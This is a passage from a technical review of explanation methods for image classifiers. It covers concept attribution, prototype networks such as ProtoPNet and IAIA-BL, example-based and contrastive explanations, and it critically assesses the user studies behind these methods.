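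They then insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers. This component has a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and rewrites the activations at each position as a mixture of a few of them, usually 16 or 32. The rest of the network receives only the rewritten version. If U_k is the activation of concept k and W_k is the weight that the later layers apply to it for this image, then

class score = Σ_k contribution_k, where contribution_k = Σ_positions W_k U_k

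The table for the toy models has this form, and its contributions add up to 3.5. Each concept's activation also splits exactly into pixel contributions, which give a map for that concept.

Sharing concepts between classes can help explain why a network confuses them. For example, the network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", and a map of the evidence for each label didn't explain why. The concept contributions showed that balls, jerseys and bare limbs had raised both scores, while one other concept had raised only the "volleyball" score and another only the "basketball" score.

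To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from most to least important and recorded how fast the class score fell. It fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by earlier methods' measures. In an early layer, deleting only a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy. These concepts contribute to every decision, so they are important but not very informative about any particular photograph.

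Even when contributions add up exactly to the score, a concept's contribution may not predict the effect of removing it, because some concepts count only together, like the yellow and the mask in the third toy model. A school bus photograph may be a real example. FaCT attributed 4.3% of its "school bus" score to a concept for yellow, yet most school buses in Wagner and colleagues' test lost their label when the colours changed. The results are compatible, because the networks were different and other concepts in FaCT may also depend on yellow. But a reader could be badly wrong to conclude from the 4.3% that yellow hardly matters.

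FaCT loses less than three percentage points of accuracy compared with the B-cos networks it starts from. The larger obstacle is that a developer can't apply it to an ordinary network already in use.

### How concepts get their words

The concepts in FaCT, CRP and CRAFT have no names at first. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried naming the six concepts from the basketball photograph with CLIP-Dissect, which names concepts automatically by comparing the images that activate a concept with the images that match each word in a list of common English words. Even after they picked the best of the top three words for each concept, only four of the names were sensible. The concept they described as a person with a shirt was named "rugby", and the one for limbs was named "flexible". A user who read that "flexible" contributed to the volleyball score would learn very little.

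Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Where is the Model Looking At?*, instead train the network with words from the beginning. Their network predicts a bird's attributes as well as its species, using a collection with 312 attributes. It represents each attribute i by a list of numbers E_i1, E_i2 and so on, and scores the attribute by how sensitive the prediction c is to them:

s_i = Σ_j ∂c / ∂E_ij

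A sentence lists the three attributes with the highest scores. For a yellowthroat, they were "yellow throat", "grey underparts" and "rounded wing". For the toy bird, the sentence should begin with the yellow head for Model 1 and the mask for Model 2.

However, the sentence explains only part of the decision, because the final prediction is a weighted sum of two others, one of which never uses the attributes. The attribute labels also describe species rather than individual photographs, so the network could report a yellow throat when a leaf hides the throat. And since s_i is a gradient, it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

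LLEXICORP uses a language model to write longer explanations of CRP's results. For each of the five most relevant channels, GPT-4o first names what the example images have in common. It then receives the original image, the channel's map and the predicted class, and explains how the named pattern appears there and why it might support the prediction. Finally, it summarises the five explanations. For a photograph labelled "American chameleon", it described these concepts:

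| Concept | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Lizards | 40.62% |
| Elongated shapes with distinct edges | 21.35% |
| Elongated green leaves or stems | 21.29% |
| Rough, scaly texture | 8.60% |
| Circular holes or openings | 8.14% |

The third row shows that the network responds to a background cue and what that cue is. But the percentages add up to exactly 100, so they seem to cover only these five channels, and a reader can't tell how much the layer's other channels contributed.

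The "holes" channel responded to the lizard's eye, and its other examples included cassette reels and the openings of birdhouses. The name fits these images, and GPT-4o's explanation adds that an eye, like a hole, is round with a clear edge. The explanation for a photograph labelled "cheeseburger" is less convincing. The third most relevant channel was named "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", and its map highlighted French fries. GPT-4o's explanation was that fries resemble these objects and often accompany cheeseburgers. The resemblance is plausible, but the channel's activity doesn't show that the network associates fries with cheeseburgers. That association came from what GPT-4o had learned about food. Its instructions also encourage such reasons by directing it to look for something that often occurs with the concept when the concept itself is absent.

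Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can also explain a classifier's label in free text when a user gives them the photograph and the label. A vision-language model that receives nothing from inside the classifier must give the same explanation for both toy models, since the photograph and the label are the same. It may mention the mask only because people use masks to identify birds. Xu and colleagues raise a similar objection to older programs that learned to write explanations from human descriptions of images, because those explanations may have little causal connection to the prediction.

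A vision-language model that classifies the photograph itself is better placed to explain its label, but its rationale is still a separate output and may not describe how it produced the label. In both cases, a direct test is to remove the property that the text names and see whether the label changes. Removing the mask would support a rationale about the mask for Model 2 and refute it for Model 1. Text that sounds sensible is evidence only of plausibility, which also matters when clinicians read written explanations.

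### What the human studies measured

Three of these papers include studies with people:

| Method | Participants | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 58 | Matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates | 72% correct |
| FaCT | 38 | Rated how interpretable concepts were, from 1 to 5 | Higher ratings than for single channels |
| LLEXICORP | 21 | Agreed or disagreed with statements about the text | 61% agreed that it identified the highlighted areas |

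In the ConEx study, each participant saw examples from ConEx and two older methods, ACE and MCD, which group activations to discover concepts. Each image had one concept highlighted, and participants looked for the same concept among five candidates from the same class, each illustrated by ten typical examples. They could choose up to three candidates or none, so the success rate for guessing is not exactly 20%. Participants were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. They also found 70% of ConEx's concepts recognisable, compared with 50% for ACE and 62% for MCD. The study is good evidence that ConEx's concepts are easier to recognise and tell apart. It doesn't show that participants understood why the network chose the class, because they could match a beak to other beaks without considering the network's decision.

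The participants also rated sets of ConEx concepts 8.5 out of 10 for how well they matched the class. GPT-4o had written the lists to describe those classes, so a high rating would be likely even if the network used none of the concepts.

In the FaCT study, participants saw the ten images that most activated each of 200 FaCT concepts and 60 single channels from a B-cos network. They rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable. Some participants saw the images with maps and others without, and the maps raised ratings by about half a point for early layers and by 2.5 points for one concept, upward curves. These results seem to concern concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without maps. Concepts selected for low ratings would probably score somewhat higher with a second group of people anyway, so the effect of the maps may be smaller than it looks. But a real improvement is likely, because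 a curve is hard to recognise in a whole photograph without some indication of where it is.

Kůr and colleagues showed participants explanations for eight images, with five concepts each. Participants agreed 78% of the time that the text described a pattern shared by the example images, 61% of the time that it identified the highlighted areas in the original image, and 65% of the time that the explanation was useful. For the most relevant concept, they agreed 85% of the time that the text identified the highlighted areas, compared with only 52% to 58% for the other four. The most relevant concept is often the object itself, which may be easier to describe.

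Most participants (83%) agreed that the final summaries added nothing to the separate descriptions, and 75% found the summaries helpful. The 83% agreement is weak evidence that the summaries are faithful to the descriptions, but not that the descriptions are faithful to the network. The study also had no group that saw deliberately wrong explanations, so it is unclear whether participants would have noticed a well-written mistake.

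None of these studies asked people to predict the network's behaviour, find a fault or classify images more accurately. The dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues came closer to testing this, but TCAV led people to reject the faulty classifier only when combined with a warning. People may need to recognise a concept to do such tasks better, but recognising it isn't enough.

### When the concept is mixed, missing or in the wrong place

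The direction for a concept can't separate properties that always appear together in its examples. Suppose a user wants to test "yellow head", but every yellow head in the examples also has a dark mask, and the random images have neither. The direction then points equally towards yellow and mask. The change in the class A score along it is (2.5 + 0.5)/√2 = 2.1 for Model 1 and (1 + 2)/√2 = 2.1 for Model 2. The user would see the same number for "yellow head" in both models, although yellow matters much more in Model 1. Region maps have the same problem, but here the name makes the answer look more specific than it is.

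To reduce this, Kim and colleagues suggest comparing a concept with a related concept instead of with random images. Here, the user would compare masked yellow heads with masked heads of other colours, so that both sets have the same mask. This comparison requires images that separate the two properties, which the user may have to find or create. Kim and colleagues also sort images by how closely they match a direction, which can reveal a mixture. When they sorted images of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the direction apparently included business suits.

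ConEx reduces mixing with the background by using outlined segments. Directions from segments scored 0.68 on its alignment measure, compared with 0.59 for directions from whole images. But a segment of a yellow beak includes both its shape and its colour, so segments can't separate the two.

Missing concepts are harder to notice. In the experiment with tagged images, the networks mostly ignored the "Z" tag on zebras. The network trained only on tagged images called anything without a "C" or "T" tag a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag almost no importance, but nobody had put the real reason for the zebra label, the absence of the other two tags, on the list of concepts. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that users can't tell from the method whether the list is complete.

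ConEx could miss many of the faults developers look for. A language model asked to describe a horse is unlikely to mention a copyright tag, and the overlap requirement favours concepts on the object over those in the background. Elisha and colleagues suggest that using concepts people find meaningful may reduce the influence of spurious cues on explanations. That would make the explanations more plausible, but if the classifier uses the background, an explanation that leaves it out is unfaithful. CRP and FaCT are better suited to finding such cues, such as the leaves behind the chameleon, because their concepts come from the network.

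The location shown for a concept can be unreliable even when the concept is right. The early layers of a convolutional network have fine maps but detect only simple patterns, so complex things such as cars have to be located on the coarser maps of later layers. In vision transformers, the patches exchange information, so a patch's activations may describe something elsewhere in the image, and a small part such as a beak may be split between patches. For transformers, ConEx therefore produces only scores for whole classes, not concept maps for individual images, and De Santis and colleagues have left transformers for later work. FaCT does produce concept maps for transformers, because its B-cos layers allow each concept to be traced back to the pixels.

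## Explaining a decision by comparison with training images

Concept-based explanations need a word for each property, and programs sometimes choose poor words. A program can show examples instead. Some networks classify a photograph by comparing its parts with parts of training images, and these comparisons also serve as the explanation. For ordinary networks, other methods find training images that resemble the photograph or that affected what the network learned.

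### ProtoPNet: matching parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. A prototype is a stored image part with which the network compares new images. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class, so a version that recognises 200 bird species has 2,000. It classifies a photograph as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7×7 grid of patches and describe each patch by a list of numbers, z.
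2. Each prototype p is a list of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance d = ‖z − p‖² between the prototype and every patch.
3. It turns each distance into a similarity, s = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]. The small constant ε keeps the result finite when a patch matches the prototype exactly.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity.
5. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get each class score.

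Suppose that the toy photograph has three patches with two numbers each, that class A has a head prototype at (0.8, 0.8), and that ε is 0.0001.

| Patch | z | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Wing | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Reeds | (0.2, 0.0) | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The head matches best, so this prototype contributes 4.61. If class A's wing prototype also has a similarity of 4.61 and both weights are 1, class A scores 9.22. If class B's wing prototype matches equally well but its head prototype has a similarity of only 1.61, class B scores 6.22. The network predicts class A, and a user can see that the difference in scores comes from the head.

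During training, the network learns to place patches near a prototype of their own class and far from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the explanation matched the bird's head to a prototype of a head (similarity 6.5) and its wing to a prototype of a wing (4.4).

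ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on birds compared with the same networks without prototypes, and it gained accuracy on two of the six. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, say that ProtoPNet explains why the network attends to a region, namely that the region resembles a prototype. This explanation is built in, because the class score is a sum of similarities. But the convolutional layers that produce z are as hard to follow as those of any other network. A matched pair of patches shows that the distance between them was small, but not which properties made it small.

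### ProtoTree: yes-or-no decisions

Following one ProtoPNet decision in full would mean going through 2,000 similarities. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, reduce this number by arranging prototypes in a decision tree, called ProtoTree. Each branching point has one prototype, and the network estimates the probability that the prototype is present somewhere in the photograph:

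P(present) = exp(−distance to the nearest patch)

A distance of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.82, and a distance of 1.5 gives 0.22. During training, every photograph goes down both branches, weighted by these probabilities, which lets the training procedure make small adjustments. After training, the tree can send a photograph down only the "present" branch whenever the probability is above 0.5. This gave the same label as the weighted version for 98.7% of the test photographs.

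In ProtoTree's decision tree, one path to "scarlet tanager" requires a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. ProtoTree routinely uses the absence of a part as evidence, which ProtoPNet's training discourages. On the 200 bird species, ProtoTree used about 202 prototypes and an average of 8.3 decisions per photograph. Its accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but the comparison isn't quite fair because ProtoTree started from a larger network that had already been trained on plant and animal photographs.

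The whole tree is small enough to print, so a developer can look for spurious cues without choosing any test photographs. Nauta and colleagues found a branch that used a green leaf to tell gray catbirds from black terns, which usually had sky or water around them in the training images. A path to "white-breasted nuthatch" included a patch of sky.

### IAIA-BL: the margins of breast lesions

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, in *IAIA-BL*. They argue that highlighting a vase may explain why a network found a vase in a photograph, but not why it called the pattern on the vase Roman rather than Asian. A radiologist likewise needs to know which features of a lesion suggest cancer. One such feature is the margin, which may be circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). Each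 of IAIA-BL's 11 prototypes belongs to one of these margin types.

When Barnett and colleagues first tried an unmodified ProtoPNet, it was accurate but relied on parts of the image without relevant medical information. They therefore had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin in 30 images, and added a penalty to the training for prototypes that responded elsewhere. IAIA-BL also averages the best 5% of matches for each prototype instead of keeping only the best one. It first scores the three margin types and then calculates a malignancy score from those scores alone:

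malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

A radiologist can therefore trace a high score to a spiculated margin, and then to the stored examples of spikes. The table compares IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet and an ordinary network, VGG-16. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random case of the type in question higher than a random case of another type, so guessing gives 0.5.

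| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for margin type | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Share of the map's strongest 5% inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Share inside the part the radiologist marked | 41% | 24% | 21% |

IAIA-BL's tie with VGG-16 suggests that constraining which parts of the image it uses did little to reduce accuracy. Its location figures are less surprising, because the extra penalty trains it to do well on them. Even so, more than half of its strongest responses fell outside the part the radiologist had marked.

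IAIA-BL predicted malignancy with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information about the patients. The test set had only 78 images, and the 95% interval for IAIA-BL was 0.74 to 0.94, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. Barnett and colleagues left out lesions with obscured or microlobulated margins, which made up 620 of their 1,136 images. They did not test whether radiologists make better decisions with the explanations.

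### Looking up training images

Prototype networks need special training. For an ordinary network, a program can search the training set for images that the network represents in a similar way. ExMatchina, a program by Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, compares the activations a of the test image with the activations b of each training image at the last convolutional layer:

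similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It then shows the training images with the highest values. The value is 1 when the two lists of activations are proportional, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), so a faint and a strong version of the same pattern count as identical.

Influence functions estimate how the classifier's output would change if a particular training image had been given slightly less weight in training. An influential image does not have to resemble the test image, and a very similar image may have had little influence if the training set contains hundreds like it.

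Measuring a training image's influence comes closer than measuring its similarity to explaining how the network came to rely on a property. Similar images show what the trained network treats as alike, which is only a clue to how it learned to do so. Prototypes give the same kind of clue, because ProtoPNet learns each one from many images and then replaces it with the nearest patch, which is not necessarily where the network learned the pattern.

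The nearest training images can still give a developer a useful clue. Suppose a developer looks them up for a photograph of a spoonbill in shallow water. If they include ducks and herons in water, the developer has a reason to suspect that the network relies on the water and to test its effect. If they all show spoonbills in water, the developer can't tell whether the network relies on the bird or the water. Influential images are ambiguous in a similar way, since a photograph may have strongly affected training through either the bird or the water.

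People seem to like explanations by example. Jeyakumar and colleagues showed 455 people recruited online a test input, the network's label and two explanations, chosen at random from up to six methods, and asked which explanation was better. For images, participants chose training examples over methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM++ in 89.6% of the comparisons that included examples. They also preferred examples for audio and heart recordings, but for text they preferred LIME's highlighted words.

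The margin for images is large, but Jeyakumar and colleagues measured only preference. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as "ship". A row of other ships makes the label "ship" look sensible, whatever the network used to recognise it, while a heat map on so small a picture is hard to read. The result is good evidence that people without technical training find examples appealing, and almost no evidence about whether they understand the network better. (Users of the Merlin bird app also preferred explanations based on parts.)

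### Similar in what respect?

Two networks can match the toy bird's head to the same stored head, one because both heads are yellow and the other because both have a dark mask. The explanation would show the same pair of patches for both networks, so a user couldn't tell which feature led to the match. Region maps have the same problem, and adding a second picture doesn't solve it, because the stored head also has a colour, a shape and a texture.

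Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, try to solve it by changing one property of the photograph at a time. They shift the hue, reduce the saturation or contrast, warp the shapes with a wave, or smooth away the texture, and then calculate

importance of a property = similarity before the change − similarity after it

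The strength of the five changes is adjusted so that each shifts the network's activations by the same average amount. Otherwise, a property could seem important only because its change was more drastic. Averaging a property's importance over the training images, with more weight for images that match the prototype well, gives its importance for the prototype in general.

Some results contradict what a person would guess. One prototype showed red webbed feet, and hue mattered much more than shape. The best matches from other species had red feet that were not webbed. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but hue had little importance, and its matches included birds with black eyes. These birds shared dark and light stripes around the eye.

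The method covers only the properties on its list. The toy bird's mask isn't one of them, though its darkness might show up as contrast and its outline as shape. The properties also overlap, since smoothing the texture can alter shapes slightly. Every change requires another run of the network. Nauta and colleagues say a statistical test confirms that the importances carry over to new images, but its tiny p-values would normally indicate a difference. The matches from other species are better evidence for that claim.

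*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If the patches come from different parts of different birds but are all the same shade of blue, the viewer can infer that the prototype stands for the colour. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of the networks it modified. This method needs no list of properties but, like comparing several saliency maps, it cannot distinguish two properties that always appear together.

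A network can rely on image properties that people barely notice. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNets on bird photographs after applying strong JPEG compression to the images of half the species, which left faint artefacts. For compressed test images of these species, the explanations looked sensible, with heads matched to heads. The similarities dropped sharply for uncompressed versions of the same images. The networks had learned to use the artefacts, but nothing in the matched patches revealed this. Smoothing the texture might have exposed some of the effect, but a high importance for "texture" would probably not lead anyone to suspect file compression.

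In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for people to see and made the networks match a stored head to a bird's stomach. The networks still gave the right label. Such noise has to be designed, so the compression result is more relevant to ordinary use, where images from different hospitals or cameras may differ in ways similar to compression. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested people and also found a gap between human judgements of similarity and those of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

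### ProDG and other recent prototype methods

Later work has tried to make prototypes practical for large, ordinary classifiers. InfoDisent works on ImageNet but can reduce accuracy, which fell from 73.3% to 64.1% for one common network, ResNet-34. EPIC finds prototypes for an already trained classifier without changing its accuracy, but it needs a collection of images to cut them from. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by using an image generator to create the prototypes, and is aimed at hospitals and other holders of private data.

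ProDG first recombines the classifier's channels so that each new channel responds, as far as possible, to one thing. It measures this by

purity = activation of the channel at its peak / √(sum of all channels' squared activations there)

If two channels have activations of 4 and 3 at that place, the purity of the stronger one is 4/5 = 0.8. If the second channel had an activation of 0, the purity would be 1. ProDG alternates between adjusting the recombination and adjusting the generator's prompts, so that the generated pictures activate one channel as purely as possible. To explain a label, it selects the channels that contributed most to the class score and shows their generated pictures, with a box around the part that activates the channel.

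The recombination cancels out in the last layer, so the classifier's outputs stay the same. Borycki and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of faithfulness, but it guarantees only that the classifier hasn't changed. A generated picture could still give a misleading impression of what a channel responds to in a real photograph. The prompts start from class names, and the generator may be unable to draw things it wasn't trained on, such as unusual medical images. Because the pictures don't come from the classifier's training set, they also can't show a developer which training images contained a spurious cue.

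In the user study, participants saw a photograph and two sets of prototypes, one based on the classifier's highest-scoring classes and one on random classes. They chose the set that matched the photograph better, so guessing would be right half the time. On ImageNet photographs, they were right 73% of the time with ProDG, 59% with InfoDisent and 57% with EPIC. This suggests that ProDG's pictures are easier to recognise. However, a participant could choose correctly by noticing that one set showed turtles and the other trucks, without learning what the classifier had used.

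Participants also ranked the three methods by how well each reflected the classifier's decision. The average ranks were close, at 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC, where lower is better. Borycki and colleagues report a significant difference between ProDG and InfoDisent but none between ProDG and EPIC, which is hard to reconcile with ProDG's average rank being much closer to InfoDisent's than to EPIC's. They used only three photographs from each of two collections and don't give the number of participants, so the rankings are weak evidence that people prefer generated prototypes to real ones.

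## Why this class and not another

A matched prototype or a named concept shows what a network recognised in a photograph. The ornithologist who asked "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" wants to know which of these things favoured the spoonbill over the flamingo. A contrastive explanation therefore accounts for the difference between two class scores, called the margin:

margin = S_A − S_B

For the toy photograph, the margin is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0 in both models. Each property contributes the points it adds to class A minus the points it adds to class B:

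| | Model 1: A | Model 1: B | Model 1: A − B | Model 2: A | Model 2: B | Model 2: A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow colour | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dark mask | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole head | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reeds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The reeds get 0, so a contrastive map leaves them out. But the head gets 1 in both models, so the map still doesn't distinguish the models.

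Splitting the margin by property shows how the two models differ. In Model 1, the colour and the mask each supply half the margin. In Model 2, the yellow reduces class A's margin, and the mask makes up for it. An explanation of class A's score alone would correctly report that yellow added a point in Model 2, but class A would have won by more without the yellow.

### Drawing a contrastive map

Most methods that can explain one class score can explain a margin instead. Elisha and colleagues describe a version of Grad-CAM that gives each channel k, with activations F^k, the weight

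α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂(S_A − S_B) / ∂F^k_ij

The method then adds up the weighted channels as usual but leaves out the final ReLU, because negative values now mark places that favour class B.

The earlier Grad-CAM example had two channels, [[4,0],[2,0]] and [[0,2],[2,0]], with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 for the class, here called A. If the weights for class B are 0.5 and −1, the weights for the contrast are the differences, 0 and 0.5.

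| Cell | Class A, before ReLU | Class B, before ReLU | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Upper right | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the ReLU, the ordinary maps for the two classes are identical, with only the upper-left cell bright, so subtracting one from the other would show no difference. The contrastive map marks two other cells, where the second channel is active and counts more heavily against class B than against class A. A bright place on a contrastive map can therefore be evidence against the losing class rather than for the winning one, and the map doesn't show which.

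### Which question does the map answer?

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* sorts the questions a map might answer along two axes, in what Elisha and colleagues call the Reference-Frame × Granularity taxonomy. The reference frame is either one class on its own or a contrast with something else. The granularity is either a narrow class, such as "sports car", or a broad group, such as "car". Each question leads to a different quantity for the map to explain:

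| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Why sports car? | Score for sports car |
| Why sports car and not convertible? | Score for sports car − score for convertible |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | Score for sports car − sum of the other cars' scores |
| Why car? | Sum of all the cars' scores |
| Why car and not truck? | Sum of the cars' scores − sum of the trucks' scores |

The taxonomy is useful mainly because it makes people state the comparison. The formula for the third question has a flaw if the scores are logits, as they are in the Grad-CAM example. In one illustration, the group "car" has ten classes. A property that adds one point to the score of all ten does not distinguish the sports car from the others, but the formula gives it 1 − 9 = −8. Subtracting the average of the other cars' scores instead of their sum would give it 0.

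Ordinary deletion tests follow the score of only one class, so Elisha and colleagues propose four new tests. The one for a contrast between two classes is the Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS):

CCS = area under the curve of [p_A(x_α) − p_B(x_α)], for α from 10% to 90%

Here p is a probability, A is the predicted class, and B is the next-highest class in the same group. x_α is the original image with its top fraction α of pixels, as ranked by the map, blacked out.

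The map in this test marks the evidence for B, the runner-up, rather than for A. If the map is right, blacking out those pixels weakens B and leaves A well ahead, so a high CCS is good. A user who asks why the network chose A over B wants the opposite map. For the version of Grad-CAM above, the opposite map has the same values with the signs reversed, so the pixels the test removes first rank last in the user's map. A high CCS is therefore only indirect support for the map the user would see.

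These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, together with those on CDROP, an older contrastive test:

| Method | CCS (higher is better) | CDROP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 7.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 8.15 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 8.40 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 5.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 7.54 |

IIA (Iterated Integrated Attributions) extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, and three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop it. It ranks first on CCS but third on CDROP. Elisha and colleagues think this shows that CDROP is unfair to focused maps. They may be right, but IIA's lead still depends on the choice of test.

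They also conclude that broad groups are easier to explain than single classes because group questions score higher, but the formulas for the two kinds of question differ too much for this comparison. The test for "Why car?" averages the fall in probability over a group of at least five classes. The classes' probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average fall can't exceed 20%. IIA's reported score on that test is 46.17, so the scores can't be plain percentages, and their scale is unclear.

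The paper calls its taxonomy "human aligned", but no users took part in its four tests, which all measure faithfulness. Miller's survey gives a reason to expect people to prefer contrastive maps, but these results don't show that the maps helped anyone understand a network better.

### Splitting the margin between concepts

A contrast needs concepts as well as regions to distinguish the two toy models. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the margin between concepts that a program finds in the network. They use CRAFT's factorisation to extract ten concepts from images of the predicted class, and they apply Integrated Gradients to the amounts of these concepts instead of to pixels. If u_i is the amount of concept i in the photograph and M is the margin as calculated from the concepts, then

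CCI_i = u_i × ∫₀¹ ∂M(αu) / ∂u_i dα

The baseline is an image with none of the concepts. A positive value means the concept favours the predicted class over the alternative, and a negative value means the reverse. The value is the sum of two parts, CCI_i = P_i + Q_i, where P_i is the effect on the predicted class and Q_i is the effect of raising or lowering the alternative.

Suppose a photograph of a beagle contains 2 units of a concept, and each unit adds 1.5 points to "beagle" and 1.8 to "English foxhound". Then P is 3, Q is −3.6, and the total is −0.6. An explanation of the beagle score alone would list this concept as strong support for "beagle", although it makes the network slightly more likely to answer "English foxhound".

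Visser and colleagues found a real case of this in a network's choice between beagle and foxhound. One of the ten beagle concepts favoured the foxhound, and another that ranked high for "beagle" in general mattered much less to this choice. Several important concepts raised both breeds' scores, so their effects partly cancelled out. When the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle. This suggests that the network confuses some pairs of breeds more than others because it has few concepts that separate them.

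Visser and colleagues tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing two concepts at a time. Removing those with the largest contrastive values shifted the margin more than removing random concepts. The advantage over an ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the alternative class. Some advantage was to be expected, since the method divides up the same margin that the test measures. They also warn that the factorisation only approximates the activations, so the order and sign of the concepts are more reliable than their exact values.

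The concepts have no names, so a user sees only example image crops. The concepts also all come from images of the predicted class, so they may not include a feature that only foxhounds have, even if its absence ruled out "foxhound". An ornithologist who wants to know that the bird's neck lacks an S-shape could have the same problem. Visser and colleagues suggest a dictionary of concepts shared by all classes as a next step. They did not test the explanations on people.

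### Swapping parts of two photographs

A counterfactual explanation shows a change that would have led to the other class, so it can include something that the original photograph lacks. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, build the change from a second photograph, which the network assigns to the other class. The method works as follows:

1. The network turns each photograph into a grid of features. For birds, the grid has 7×7 cells.
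2. A program replaces one cell of the first grid with one cell of the second, and the rest of the network calculates new scores. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 combinations.
3. It keeps the swap that most increases the probability of the other class.
4. It repeats the search, leaving out the cells already used, until the label changes.

The result is a pair of boxes, one on each bird, indicating that the first bird would look more like the other species if the part in its box looked like the part in the other box. In one example, the network had labelled a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird. The red spot on its wing was hardly visible, and the program copied a red spot from another photograph. A saliency map of the first photograph could not have marked a spot that wasn't clearly visible.

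The boxes also depend on the alternative class, as they should. When Goyal and colleagues replaced the second photograph with another of the same species, the first swap fell on the same cell of the original bird photograph 78% of the time. When they used a different species, this dropped to 42%.

In the toy models, the method would find that Model 2 changes its answer when an unmasked yellow head replaces the masked one. It would find nothing for Model 1, which gives class A at least as many points as class B for every combination of colour, mask and reeds, so there is no photograph of "class B" to copy from. Model 1's margin can still be explained, half by colour and half by mask, because two scores can always be contrasted, even when no counterfactual exists.

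The explanations are more complex than a single pair of boxes suggests. Changing the label took an average of 5.3 swaps when the two species had similar attributes and 7.4 when Goyal and colleagues picked the second species at random, but most of their published examples show only the first swap. The network also never processes the pasted picture that illustrates the result, because the method swaps features inside the network. Each feature cell can contain information from a wide area of the photograph, so the box may not show everything that changed.

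In one swap, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Only 20% of the swaps joined the same body part on both birds. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) also requires both regions to show the same part, and it searches several photographs of the other class at once. It reports explanations that are 27% more consistent in matching parts and need fewer swaps. These explanations are easier to read, but the program had chosen the legs because that swap raised the other class's score the most, so a rule against such swaps may also hide something strange about the network.

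### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues tested whether their explanations could teach people to distinguish two bird species. Their 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, practised on nine photographs per session and then classified five without help. After a mistake in practice, some saw the counterfactual boxes, some saw a Grad-CAM map, and some learned only that they were wrong.

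| Feedback after a mistake | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual boxes | 78.8% |
| Grad-CAM map | 74.3% |
| "Wrong" only | 71.1% |

The differences may be due to chance. Goyal and colleagues report 87% confidence that the boxes work better than no explanation, below the usual 95%, and only 51% confidence that they work better than Grad-CAM. A smaller test with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning showed a larger gain, from 61.7% to 72.4%.

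*SCOUT* (2020) ran a similar experiment with better controls. It darkened everything outside the counterfactual regions, so that learners could not pick up differences elsewhere in the picture. These learners reached 95% accuracy, compared with 60% for those who saw randomly chosen regions and 77% for those who saw the whole photographs. The whole photographs contained all the same information and more, so the regions seem to have helped by directing attention to the right place.

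Both experiments measured what people learned about birds. People will learn well from a region that distinguishes two species whether or not the network relied on it, so good results don't show that an explanation is faithful. They also don't show that the learners could predict the network's mistakes.

### Generated images and the dermatology audit

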